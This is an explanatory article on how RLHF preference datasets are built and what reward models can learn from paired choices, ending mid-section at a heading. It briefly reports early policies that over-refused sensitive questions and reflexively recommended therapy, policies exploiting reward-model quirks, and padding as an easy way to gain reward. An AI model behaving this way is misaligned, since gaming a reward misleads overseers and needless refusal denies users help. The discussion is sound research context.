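# How preference datasets are made: prompts, candidate responses and human labels as separate sources of bias

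## What a preference dataset is and the three stages that produce it

A preference dataset is a collection of people's choices between pieces of text. Each record holds a prompt (a request, or the conversation so far), two or more candidate responses, and a label showing which response someone preferred. Companies that build chatbots use these datasets in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training a language model on judgements of its output. They first train a reward model on the records to give a numerical score to any response to a prompt, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. Researchers call the chatbot in this second step the policy.

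A record is made in three stages. Somebody writes a prompt, one or more language models usually generate the candidate responses, and a labeller (usually a person, sometimes another AI model) picks one. A mistake at any stage affects the reward model's scores, and you can't tell from the scores alone which stage it came from.

### One record and the reason for collecting it

Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies his RLHF textbook, gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A credits Rayleigh scattering, in which molecules in the air scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. Response B mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff", and attributes the colour to physics in general. The labeller picks A. The record contains only the prompt, the two responses and that choice.

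It doesn't record why A was chosen. A is more specific, more formal and, at 23 words to 19, a little longer, and any of these could be the reason. It also doesn't show that A is a good answer. The chosen response is only better than the alternatives shown, as Lambert points out in the textbook chapter *Preference Data*, and sometimes every response shown is wrong.

Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can build preference pairs automatically, without asking for anyone's opinion. But no one knows how to write a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone, so for those developers have to ask people. They do ask people to write some good answers, but Lambert's intuition is that both people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Developers could also ask for marks out of ten. *What Does Preference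 Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the usual objection that people find it much easier to state a preference than to assign calibrated scores. For marks to be calibrated, a seven would have to mean the same thing from one labeller to another and from one day to the next. A comparison records less than a score, but the labeller only has to say which answer is better.

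### From choices to scores, and from scores to a policy

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer the developers have swapped for one that outputs a single number. OpenAI built one like this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The records contain choices and no numbers, so the developers need an assumption that links the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. With s(p, r) for the score of response r to prompt p, it reads:

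P(rA preferred to rB | p) = σ(s(p, rA) − s(p, rB)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The probability that a labeller prefers A to B depends only on A's score minus B's, which the logistic function σ converts into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change this probability, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged 0.

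Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. If r⁺ is the chosen response and r⁻ the rejected one, the loss for one record is:

loss = −log σ(s(p, r⁺) − s(p, r⁻))

If a reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, its loss on that pair is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the chosen response scores two points lower. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset by raising the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. Disagreement among labellers limits how far the gap grows. If 70% of labellers choose A over B, the average loss on that pair is lowest when A scores 0.85 points higher, which corresponds to a predicted 70% probability that a labeller chooses A.

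The scores can therefore serve as predictions. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that reward models trained only on choices about helpfulness gave accurate probabilities on comparisons held back from training. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident.

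Next comes the policy. It receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely in future. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with:

objective = average of s(p, r) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. Bai and colleagues used a β of 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without it. In this arrangement the policy never trains on the labelled pairs themselves. Everything the labellers expressed has to pass through the reward model. (Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy on the pairs directly.)

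### The three factors

The three stages have a compact mathematical form. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write p for the prompt, rA and rB for the candidate responses and y for the label, and give the probability of a record as a product:

Pr(p, rA, rB, y) = Pr(p) · Pr(rA, rB | p) · Pr(y | p, rA, rB)

This factorization is just the chain rule of probability, which holds for any four quantities. It is useful because each factor depends on different people and different decisions.

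The prompt distribution, Pr(p), is how often each kind of request appears. It depends on who writes the prompts and what they are asked to write. The response distribution, Pr(rA, rB | p), determines which pairs of answers labellers see for a given prompt. It depends on the choice of models, the randomness in their output and any rule for pairing responses. The label distribution, Pr(y | p, rA, rB), is how often labellers choose A over B for a given prompt and pair. It depends on who the labellers are, their instructions and the interface they use.

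Prompts, responses and labels affect the training loss differently. Pukdee and colleagues proved that minimising the loss amounts to matching the reward model's predicted probability to the actual share of choices for each pair of responses, weighted by how often the pair occurs. The labels therefore set the probabilities to be matched, while the prompts and responses determine how much weight each pair gets. A pair that never occurs gets no weight, so the reward model will still score those responses if it is later given them, but no record of that comparison has constrained the scores.

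Movva and colleagues draw two definitions from the formula. A *measurable preference* is a feature that differs between the responses in a pair. In their example, a dataset cannot measure a preference between secular and traditional values if both responses in every pair are secular or both are traditional, no matter how many labellers take part or how careful they are. Measurable preferences depend only on the prompts and responses, so a developer can examine them before paying for any labels. An *expressed preference* is a feature that predicts the label.

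A preference can be measurable, because the responses differ in some feature, without being expressed in people's choices. Movva and colleagues applied an automated method for finding such features to Community Alignment, a public dataset of conversations about values. In 12% of its records, the responses differed in whether their answers depended on the user's circumstances. That difference changed a response's chance of being chosen by one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. An emphasis on sustainability lowered it by 34 points.

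The sustainability figure also shows how easily an expressed preference can be misread, in this case as hostility to environmentalism. Three quarters of the dataset's labellers place themselves in the political centre or on the left, and when Movva and colleagues read the records, they found that sustainability was mostly unrelated to what the user had asked. An expressed preference is a correlation between a feature and a choice, and a reward model can learn it whether or not the feature caused the choice.

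### Two early datasets

Two datasets from 2022 show how differently developers can divide the work. They were built with models far weaker than today's, but their makers described how they collected the data in unusual detail.

For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two responses to each message. The worker chose one, and the conversation continued from it. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. Bai and colleagues ran two separate tasks this way. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with any text-based job and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and chose the *more harmful* response, so the label marked the worse of the two.

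Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred a response. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and treated all the others equally. They mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They chose their regular workers from the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, based on how sophisticated and varied those people's dialogues were rather than on the quality of their labels.

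Most of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model came from customers trying out earlier versions in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with its models. Contractors who had passed a screening test then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Since they had usually not written the prompt, they had to guess what the writer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that the guess could be wrong. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged responses to their own prompts, so they knew what they had asked for, but people in that position may reward a response for agreeing with them.

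| | HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | InstructGPT (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | The same crowdworkers who gave the labels | Customers (26,584 training prompts) and labellers (6,623) |
| Source of responses | Mostly models with 52 billion parameters | Mostly models trained on human-written answers, some trained with RLHF |
| Responses per prompt | 2 | 4 to 9 |
| Labellers | Crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI |
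| Form of the label | A choice of the more helpful or the more harmful response | A ranking |
| Size | About 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons | 33,207 training prompts, with 6 to 36 pairs each |
| Agreement | About 63%, crowdworkers with researchers | 72.6%, labellers with one another |

The two agreement figures measure different things, so they do not show that OpenAI had the better labellers. Both are also closer than is desirable to the 50% that random choices would give.

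Anthropic's models improved while it was collecting HH-RLHF, and the later models wrote responses for far more of the helpfulness comparisons than the red-teaming ones. About 42,000 of the 44,000 red-teaming comparisons came from the initial model, while 74,000 of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons came from later and better systems. These systems either used a reward model to pick the best of several drafts (usually 16) or had already been trained with RLHF. In the combined data used to train a reward model, almost all the best responses were therefore answers to harmless requests.

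HH-RLHF also shows that the stages can affect one another. In a conversation, the chosen response becomes part of the next prompt, so each label changes the later prompts and responses. Under the red-teaming rule, every choice made the conversation worse. The formula as written treats records as independent, though Movva and colleagues note that it extends to conversations.

Bai and colleagues blame this rule for a fault in their early policies, which gave the same exaggerated reply to remotely sensitive questions and recommended therapy to users who had expressed any displeasure. Beyond the first turn, they argue, the data contained no sophisticated responses to harmful requests. The policies could learn what to avoid but had no examples of a good reply, such as explaining to the user why a request was harmful. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers had not yet tested it by collecting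 data under the opposite rule. They partly remedied the fault by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts when training the policy. They advised others to have workers choose the better response, although in early trials some workers got confused when they had to provoke harm and reward harmlessness at once.

### Bias and noise

Faults like that one are biases, which are systematic departures from what the makers of a dataset want it to measure. Random noise is error with no consistent direction, such as a misclick or a random choice between two equally good answers.

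More labels help with random mistakes but not with a bias that labellers share. Suppose that 80% of attentive labellers would choose A over B, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39. If one label in ten is then accidentally given to the other response, A's share falls to 74% and the gap to 1.05. A still wins, and more labels will make this clearer. Suppose instead that labellers favour longer responses regardless of content, that B is longer, and that A's share falls to 45%. The reward model then ranks B first, and ten times as many labels from the same people would only strengthen the evidence for that ranking.

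Bias can also pass checks that catch noise. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against one while scoring them with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave the policy higher scores than the other did, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit that model's quirks. The test is good at detecting quirks specific to one half of the data. But the same people produced both halves under the same instructions, so the reward models may well share any bias that came from those people or instructions. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that correlated failures limit the test.

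What counts as a bias depends on whom the model is meant to serve. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, on prompts from OpenAI's customers. More than 96% of the data was in English. This is a large distortion if the aim is to serve everybody, but not if it is to serve those customers. Some labels may not reflect a preference at all. *Measuring human preferences in RLHF is a social science problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes genuine preferences from non-attitudes (answers from people with no real view), preferences that people construct on the spot, and measurement artifacts.

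InstructGPT had two faults that may have come from different stages of making its dataset. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. When asked what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the first fault arose because few training prompts contained a false premise, and the second partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. They report no experiment testing either explanation. If both explanations are right, the first fault calls for more prompts with false premises and the second for new labels collected under different instructions, and neither change would do much to fix the other fault.

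### What developers disclose today

Outsiders can rarely attempt even this much diagnosis on a current model. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases of human preference data are the HelpSteer datasets from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Nobody outside the companies that build the latest models knows how they divide the labelling between people and AI.

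Developers publish little about their preference data, partly for commercial reasons. They buy much of it from specialist vendors in weekly batches. A small contract costs about $500,000, and the default terms often forbid the buyer to release the data. The instructions given to labellers normally stay private too. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT and later deleted them. He recovered a copy and put it on his textbook's website. He writes that for most commercial models, outsiders cannot check whether the trained model reflects what the labellers were told to reward.

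## What a reward model can and cannot learn from the pairs

Even complete records and instructions don't let a developer recover everything about people's preferences. Some quantities never enter the training loss, so no number of pairs will determine them. Others enter it only in combination. A reward model can therefore predict the recorded choices as well as possible and still be badly wrong about new ones.

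### Scores on different prompts

The zero point of the scores never enters the loss, and it can be different for every prompt. Take any function c of the prompt and define new scores:

s′(p, r) = s(p, r) + c(p)

Adding an amount c(p) that depends only on the prompt to every response's score does not change the loss on any dataset of pairs. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, and c(p) cancels from that difference because both responses answer the same prompt. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same short proof. A reward model could therefore score every answer about tax 50 points above every answer about cooking, and this gap would not affect its loss, whatever the labellers chose.

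This does no harm if the developer only compares answers to the same prompt, for instance to pick the best of several drafts, or uses GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and standardises the scores within the group. But GRPO removes only a shift that all the responses to a prompt share. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) scored identical responses under prompts that differed only in the race or gender they mentioned. Skywork, an open reward model, gave higher scores under the white and male prompts. The gap was wider for responses that the policy had written for those prompts, so the shift was not the same for all responses, and GRPO would not remove all of it.

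The constant matters to anyone who compares scores across prompts, for example to keep the highest-scoring tenth of a large training set or to reject every answer below a fixed score. Such comparisons could in theory be meaningless, but trained reward models' scores vary across prompts more predictably than the loss requires. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models. With one of their reward models, a linear predictor given only the prompt explained between 46% and 59% of the variation in a language model's average score on new prompts.

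They speculate about two possible reasons. Preference datasets usually have many prompts with few responses each, which may push a reward model towards a single scale. Some responses, such as refusals, may also lose comparisons regardless of the prompt. An offset could also be predictable but wrong, as it would be if a model always overrated answers about tax.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested whether the offsets are useful. They pooled 1,512 answers to 378 prompts from HelpSteer, each with a human rating for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each of six open reward models, they kept the 30% of answers with the highest scores and averaged their human ratings. The averages were between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with an expected 2.83 for picking at random and 3.73 for picking the answers with the highest human ratings.

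They then subtracted from each score the reward model's average score on twelve other responses to the same prompt. This does not change the rankings within a prompt, but the average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three reward models trained on pairs and by 0.07 to 0.15 for the three trained on ratings. The per-prompt offsets had therefore contained real information about which prompts had good answers. The pairwise loss does not favor useful offsets, so in the models trained on pairs they presumably come from the underlying language model or from the regularities that Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest.

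But the offsets are only partly informative. In HelpSteer2, a later dataset in the series, average human ratings hardly differ from prompt to prompt, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. Fixed cut-offs also transferred poorly between datasets. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the HelpSteer data kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2.

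Training a reward model on the missing quantity, each prompt's average rating, can help it select better answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on ratings, with one part of the loss for differences between answers to the same prompt and another for each prompt's average. Some models received the correct averages, some received averages shuffled between prompts, and some received none. At the larger of two sizes (1.7 billion parameters), models with the correct averages selected answers rated 0.12 points higher than models with none, and 0.11 higher than models with shuffled ones. However, the models without averages were slightly better at ranking answers within a prompt (76.1% against 75.3%). Common benchmarks test only this ranking, so a developer who relied on one would have picked the model that was worse at selecting answers. It is less clear how much the better selection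 matters. In a preliminary test, the researchers fine-tuned a model on answers selected with and without the averages and found no difference in the result.

Another way to get comparable scores is to train on single responses instead of pairs. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 responses, each labelled by how satisfied the user seemed in later messages. Across prompts, it separated welcome from unwelcome responses better than models trained on pairs did. But the same automatic method produced the labels for both training and testing, which favours their model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the answers the model selected on HelpSteer were rated 3.24, no better than the rest.

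### From recorded choices to choices on new pairs

Differences between scores on the same prompt are another matter, because the records do contain information about them. Whether it carries over to pairs that nobody labelled depends on how the developer collected the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out conditions taken from causal inference, the statistics of what would have happened in other circumstances. They suppose that each labeller has a choice they would make for every possible prompt and pair, including all those they never see. Recorded choices reveal these hypothetical ones, on average, under three conditions:

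- Consistency: the label in the record is the choice that this labeller would make for exactly this prompt and pair.
- No confounding: the prompts and responses a labeller sees are unrelated to what that labeller would prefer.
- Overlap: every combination of a prompt and two responses has some chance of occurring in the data.

If all three hold, the share of labellers who chose A in the data equals the share who would choose A if everyone saw the pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that share gives the score difference:

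s(p, rA) − s(p, rB) = log(share choosing A / share choosing B)

Taken literally, overlap would require collecting every pair of texts that a language model might write, which is impossible. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore give a weaker version. They assume that a response's score depends only on a limited set of features, some belonging to the prompt (its topic, the type of task) and some to the response (its accuracy, tone or length). They call this assumption latent sufficiency. If it holds, the data only needs to include every combination of features, and a reward model can predict the choice on a new pair from old pairs with the same features. If different kinds of labeller want different things, the data needs to include every combination for each kind.

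Inconsistencies arise during labeling. The interface may record the wrong response, or the labeler's choice may depend on something missing from the record, such as which response appeared on the left.

Confounding usually arises at the prompt stage, when people write their own prompts and then label the answers. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics and also like detailed answers full of jargon. The dataset then contains few judgements of such answers by anyone else, so a reward model may learn the experts' preference as if everyone shared it. Assigning prompts to labellers at random prevents this, but sending all the medical prompts to doctors reintroduces the confounding at the label stage. The researchers simulated confounding with HH-RLHF's helpfulness and red-teaming tasks and found that it made reward models much worse at predicting preferences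 under one task's goal on the other task's prompts.

Overlap fails when some combinations of features are rare or missing in the data. This can happen because of the responses alone or because of the prompts and responses together. Complete answers are seldom short, so a dataset may contain very few that are both. Prompts about work tend to get formal replies, so the reward model has few informal replies to those prompts to learn from.

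Latent sufficiency concerns the list of features more than the collection of data. If the list omits something labellers care about, the estimates for the other features absorb part of its effect.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and weaker ones may be enough for a developer with data from several sources. Meeting the conditions also ensures only that the reward model correctly predicts what labellers would choose, and a labeller who always picks the longer answer can satisfy all of them.

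### Four datasets with two features

A small example shows how each stage can mislead a reward model. Suppose that a response has only two features, quality and length, and that the score is a weighted sum:

s = w_quality × quality + w_length × length

The developer intends the weights (2, 0) for quality and length. An extra unit of quality should add 2 to the log-odds of a response being chosen, and extra length should add nothing. In the Bradley–Terry model, these log-odds are the difference between the two responses' scores. At first, the labellers agree with the developer's weights.

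Suppose the two responses in every pair are equally long. The length difference is then zero in every record, so w_length has no effect on the loss. The weights (2, 0), (2, 5) and (2, −5) all fit equally well, and the result depends on where training started and on any penalty for large weights. A penalty would set w_length to zero, which happens to be right here. If people had wanted longer answers, the records would be the same, but zero would be wrong.

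Suppose instead that a response one unit better is always one unit longer. For a pair that differs by d units of quality, the log-odds are (w_quality + w_length) × d. The records determine only that the two weights sum to 2. Among weights with that sum, (1, 1) has the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent from zero also ends there, because every record changes both weights by the same amount.

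This model gives the right probability for every pair in the data, and would do the same on held-out test pairs, where the better response is also longer. But if two responses are equally good and one is a unit longer, the model predicts that the longer one wins 73% of the time, while labellers would split evenly. If one response is a unit better but a unit shorter, the model predicts an even split, while labellers would choose that response 88% of the time. A policy trained on these scores would gain as much from a unit of padding as from a unit of quality, and padding is usually easier to produce.

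Varying the two features independently would solve this, provided the labellers still want what the developer wants. Suppose they slightly prefer longer answers and follow the weights (2, 0.5). The reward model learns those weights, and a response that differs only in being one unit longer wins 62% of the time. The model describes the labellers correctly and is biased only relative to the developer's intention.

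Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analyses labels of this kind by splitting the log-odds into three parts:

log-odds = default + attention × difference in value

Here "value" is what a labeller would conclude after weighing everything relevant, "attention" is how much the difference in value between responses affects their choice in the time they spend, and "default" covers habits and first impressions. A consistent taste for concise answers or familiar formats fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the reward model includes it in the score. Xing proves that no method can separate the three parts from choices alone. The 0.5 for length could come from labellers who would want longer answers on reflection, or from labellers who were in a hurry.

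Attention causes a similar ambiguity. With no default, a difference in value of 2 with attention of 0.1 produces the same 55% majority as a difference of 0.2 with attention of 1. A nearly even vote may therefore mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that most labellers missed. Collecting more votes makes the 55% estimate more precise but doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

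For the last dataset, we assume that length should sometimes count. An extra unit of length adds 1 to a response's log-odds of winning when the prompt asks for an explanation and subtracts 1 when it asks for a summary. Among pairs of equal quality that differ by one unit of length, the longer response therefore wins 73% of the time on explanations and 27% on summaries. If 80% of the prompts ask for explanations, the longer response wins 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27% = 64% of the time overall, and a model that ignores the type of prompt learns a length weight of +0.57. If only 20% ask for explanations, the model learns a weight of −0.57, even though the same people are judging the same kinds of responses.

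Real reward models take the prompt as input. If they can distinguish the two types of prompt and the training data contains enough of both, they can learn that length helps in one and hurts in the other. The problem remains where one type is rare or the wording doesn't reveal the type. A feature of the prompt that raised or lowered every response's score equally would cancel, like c(p). But Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that most features of prompts also change what makes a response good, as when a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing.

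| Dataset | Length weight learned | Predicted wins for a response one unit longer, equal in quality | Actual wins | Stage | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length never differs within a pair | Undetermined | Undetermined | 50% | Responses | Pairs that differ in length |
| Length always tracks quality | 1 | 73% | 50% | Responses | Pairs in which the better response is shorter |
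| Labellers like length | 0.5 | 62% | 62% (50% intended) | Labels | Labels from other people or under other instructions |
| Two prompt types, 80% to 20%, which the model can't tell apart | 0.57 | 64% | 73% or 27% | Prompts | Prompts that reveal their type, with enough of each |

Ten times as many records from the same sources would not change any figure in this table, but a different kind of record would help. Where length tracks quality, for instance, the developer could add a second batch in which the better response is always *shorter* by the same amount. The first batch fixes w_quality + w_length at 2 and the second fixes w_quality − w_length at 2, so together they give w_quality = 2 and w_length = 0. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves a similar general result, that a model can identify the features that determine the reward if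 the data come from several environments that differ only in how the spurious features behave. Spurious features are those that go along with the labels without being a reason for preferring a response.

Other gaps require asking labellers a different question. Some reward models estimate an average score for each response and the spread around it, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that pairs can't determine both. Knowing the probability that each response meets each of two fixed standards is enough to determine them.

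Most real datasets are less extreme than the example, with features that are only partly correlated. Pukdee and colleagues measure how close a dataset is to the first two rows of the table with a quantity they call connectivity. For a score that is a weighted sum of features, connectivity depends on how much the pairs differ in the combination of features that varies least. (Formally, it is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of average products of feature differences, after rescaling to the responses the model will score.) It is zero when length never differs. It is also zero when length tracks quality, because no pair then differs in length *minus* quality.

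If the differences in quality and length have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the smallest eigenvalue is a tenth of its value without correlation. Pukdee and colleagues' upper limit on the squared error in score differences is then ten times as high, provided that quality and length vary independently in the responses to be scored. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar saw this effect in an experiment with correlated features, where accuracy fell on pairs that broke the correlation.

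Pukdee and colleagues also computed connectivity for real data. They trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, then tested all four models on pairs from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions.

| Training data | Connectivity to the test pairs (× 10⁻⁴) | Average gap between scores | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
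| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets that emphasize safety, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, had the lowest connectivity and the lowest accuracy. But accuracy did not always rise with connectivity. PKU-SafeRLHF had slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity, and SHP had the highest connectivity but only the second-highest accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to its larger gaps between scores, since it takes more error to reverse the order of two responses when their scores are further apart. Four datasets are too few to show how much connectivity and score gaps each contribute to accuracy.

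### Choices that no scores can fit

The example assumed that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, which requires odds to multiply. If 73% of labellers prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the model implies that 88% prefer A to C. If only 60% do, no set of scores can reproduce all three figures.

Pukdee and colleagues prove a result that connects this requirement to the way a developer makes the pairs. Suppose that, for each prompt, the chosen response comes from one distribution, p⁺, and the rejected response comes independently from another, p⁻. Choices then follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the score

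s(p, r) = log [ p⁺(r | p) / p⁻(r | p) ]

Conversely, any choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model could have come from such a process. A developer can set one up deliberately by having one language model write the good responses and another the bad ones. The score then measures how much more typical a response is of the first language model than of the second, so it includes any habit that distinguishes the two, even one unrelated to quality. If someone makes the chosen response by editing the rejected one, the two responses are no longer independent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for the data.

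When no scores fit the labellers' preferences exactly, training finds the scores that fit best (measured by KL divergence), giving more weight to frequent pairs. These scores can rank the responses wrongly even when most labellers prefer the better response in every pair. In an example from Xing, A is the best of three responses, B is second and C is last. The difference between B and C is easy to see and the others are not, so 60% of labellers prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. If all three pairs occur equally often, the fitted scores put B first and predict that only 47% of labellers would choose A over B.

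With equal numbers of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their total wins. B ranks above A because its win rates add up to 128% (40% + 88%), while A's add up to 120% (60% + 60%). If labellers had compared only A and B, A would have come first.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of more data in such a case. They built two artificial sets of choices with the same best-fitting scores, one that followed the Bradley–Terry model and one that did not. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points in the first set and from 10.2 to 6.6 in the second. The learned scores approached the best-fitting scores in both sets, but in the second set even the best-fitting scores gave the wrong probabilities.

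The misfit was real but small in the one large set of human votes that Xing examined. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. In 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could produce it. The share expected from chance alone was 2.5% (p = 0.008). Fitting scores anyway lost 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, some of which was sampling noise. The finding weakens to p = 0.06 if ties count as half a win for each side. The votes also mix many prompts and voters, which can produce cycles even if each person is perfectly consistent.

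If other datasets are similar, the biases in the two-feature example deserve more attention than the Bradley–Terry assumption. The model fits the choices perfectly whether the responses never differ in length, length tracks quality, or labellers simply like longer responses, so all three datasets would pass a test of fit.

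## Choosing the prompts and who writes them

Developers can hire people to write prompts, collect them from users, reuse published collections or generate them with language models. Each source supplies some kinds of request far more often than others, which affects what a reward model can learn even if every label is correct. Developers must also decide whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the responses to it. That person knows best what the prompt meant, but their goals and opinions then influence both the prompt and the label.

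### Four sources of prompts

Developers can hire writers to produce the kinds of prompt they want. For *HelpSteer* (2023), the first dataset in NVIDIA's series, the data vendor Scale AI wrote about half of the 10,459 prompts, and the rest came from automatic templates. The researchers included five kinds of task that were scarce in Open Assistant, an earlier dataset built by volunteers: rewriting, summarising, classifying, extracting information and answering questions about a supplied text. Ordering prompts this way fills the gaps that a developer knows about. But the proportion of each task follows the developer's plan, so it doesn't show how often real users want a summary, for example.

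User traffic shows what people ask for, but only the people who use that service. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. By February 2026 it had collected more than 600,000 prompts, about 89% of them in French. Science and technology accounted for 18%, education for 14% and health for 3%. The site's makers suspect that heavy use in schools explains this mix. They expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site in 2026 through a single digital skills programme.

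Visitors don't create accounts, so nobody can reweight these prompts to match the French population. Before publication, the makers also drop the roughly 5% of conversations in which a language model detects personal data, which probably reduces the share of the most personal requests.

Many public datasets reuse prompts from older user conversations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes its prompts from ShareGPT, about 90,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered by April 2023, and WildChat, a million conversations ending in April 2024. The researchers used stratified sampling, grouping WildChat prompts by topic and complexity and ShareGPT prompts by language, then drawing from each group. Of the 40,476 records, 46% are general requests, 22% coding, 20% in languages other than English and 12% STEM. The finer proportions follow ShareGPT: 38% of the coding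 records concern Python and 30% of the multilingual ones are in Chinese. The researchers removed potentially unsafe prompts, so this dataset alone would give a reward model almost no examples of how to answer a harmful request.

Old prompts may also be easy, since Wang and colleagues suggest that people asked less of chatbots in early 2023 because the models could do less. They use this to explain why labellers of the multilingual records, whose prompts came from ShareGPT, tended to report slight preferences, while labellers of the other records reported strong ones. Two models may do about equally well on an easy prompt. But a different company supplied the multilingual labellers and may have trained them to be more cautious. The coding records support this second explanation, since their prompts also came from ShareGPT but their labellers reported strong preferences.

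Language models can write prompts in any quantity, but the prompts don't always match the instructions. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, generated 3,298 prompts to test whether chatbots agree with users too readily. Each was supposed to apply one of seven kinds of pressure, such as flattery or hostility. Two other models then examined 210 of the prompts without being told which kind to expect. Both detected the intended kind in 76% of these prompts, but they agreed that it was the dominant kind in only 23%. A developer who counted the prompts by their intended kind would therefore misjudge the mix.

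### Why the mix matters even with perfect labels

Suppose that every labeller is careful and wants exactly what the developer wants. The mix of prompts still matters, because the value of a feature such as brevity depends on the task. In the earlier example with two types of prompt, extra length always helped in one and always hurt in the other. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a more realistic case, in which each task has its own best level of conciseness and the score falls with the squared distance from it. With z for a response's conciseness and γ for the best level, one such score is:

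s = −½ (z − γ)²

Let γ be 4 for summaries and 2 for stories, and suppose that labellers compare responses with a conciseness of 2, 3 and 4. If half the prompts ask for each task and the reward model can't distinguish the tasks, the response with a conciseness of 3 wins 60% of its comparisons with either of the others. It gets the highest score, although it isn't the best response for either task. If 80% of the prompts ask for summaries, the most concise response gets the highest score instead, even though the labellers' tastes haven't changed.

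A reward model that can tell the two requests apart still needs pairs of responses that differ in the relevant feature, and whether they differ depends partly on the prompts. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports how often one response in a pair shows more of a given trait than the other. For structured formatting, such as headings and lists, the figure was 71% in votes from public comparison sites and 20% in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and other contested topics. For conciseness, the figures were 47% and 79%. The paper attributes these gaps to the different subject matter, although the responses also came from different models. A developer would learn little from PRISM about when people like bullet points, even if its labels were perfect.

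### Prompts that ask for a particular style

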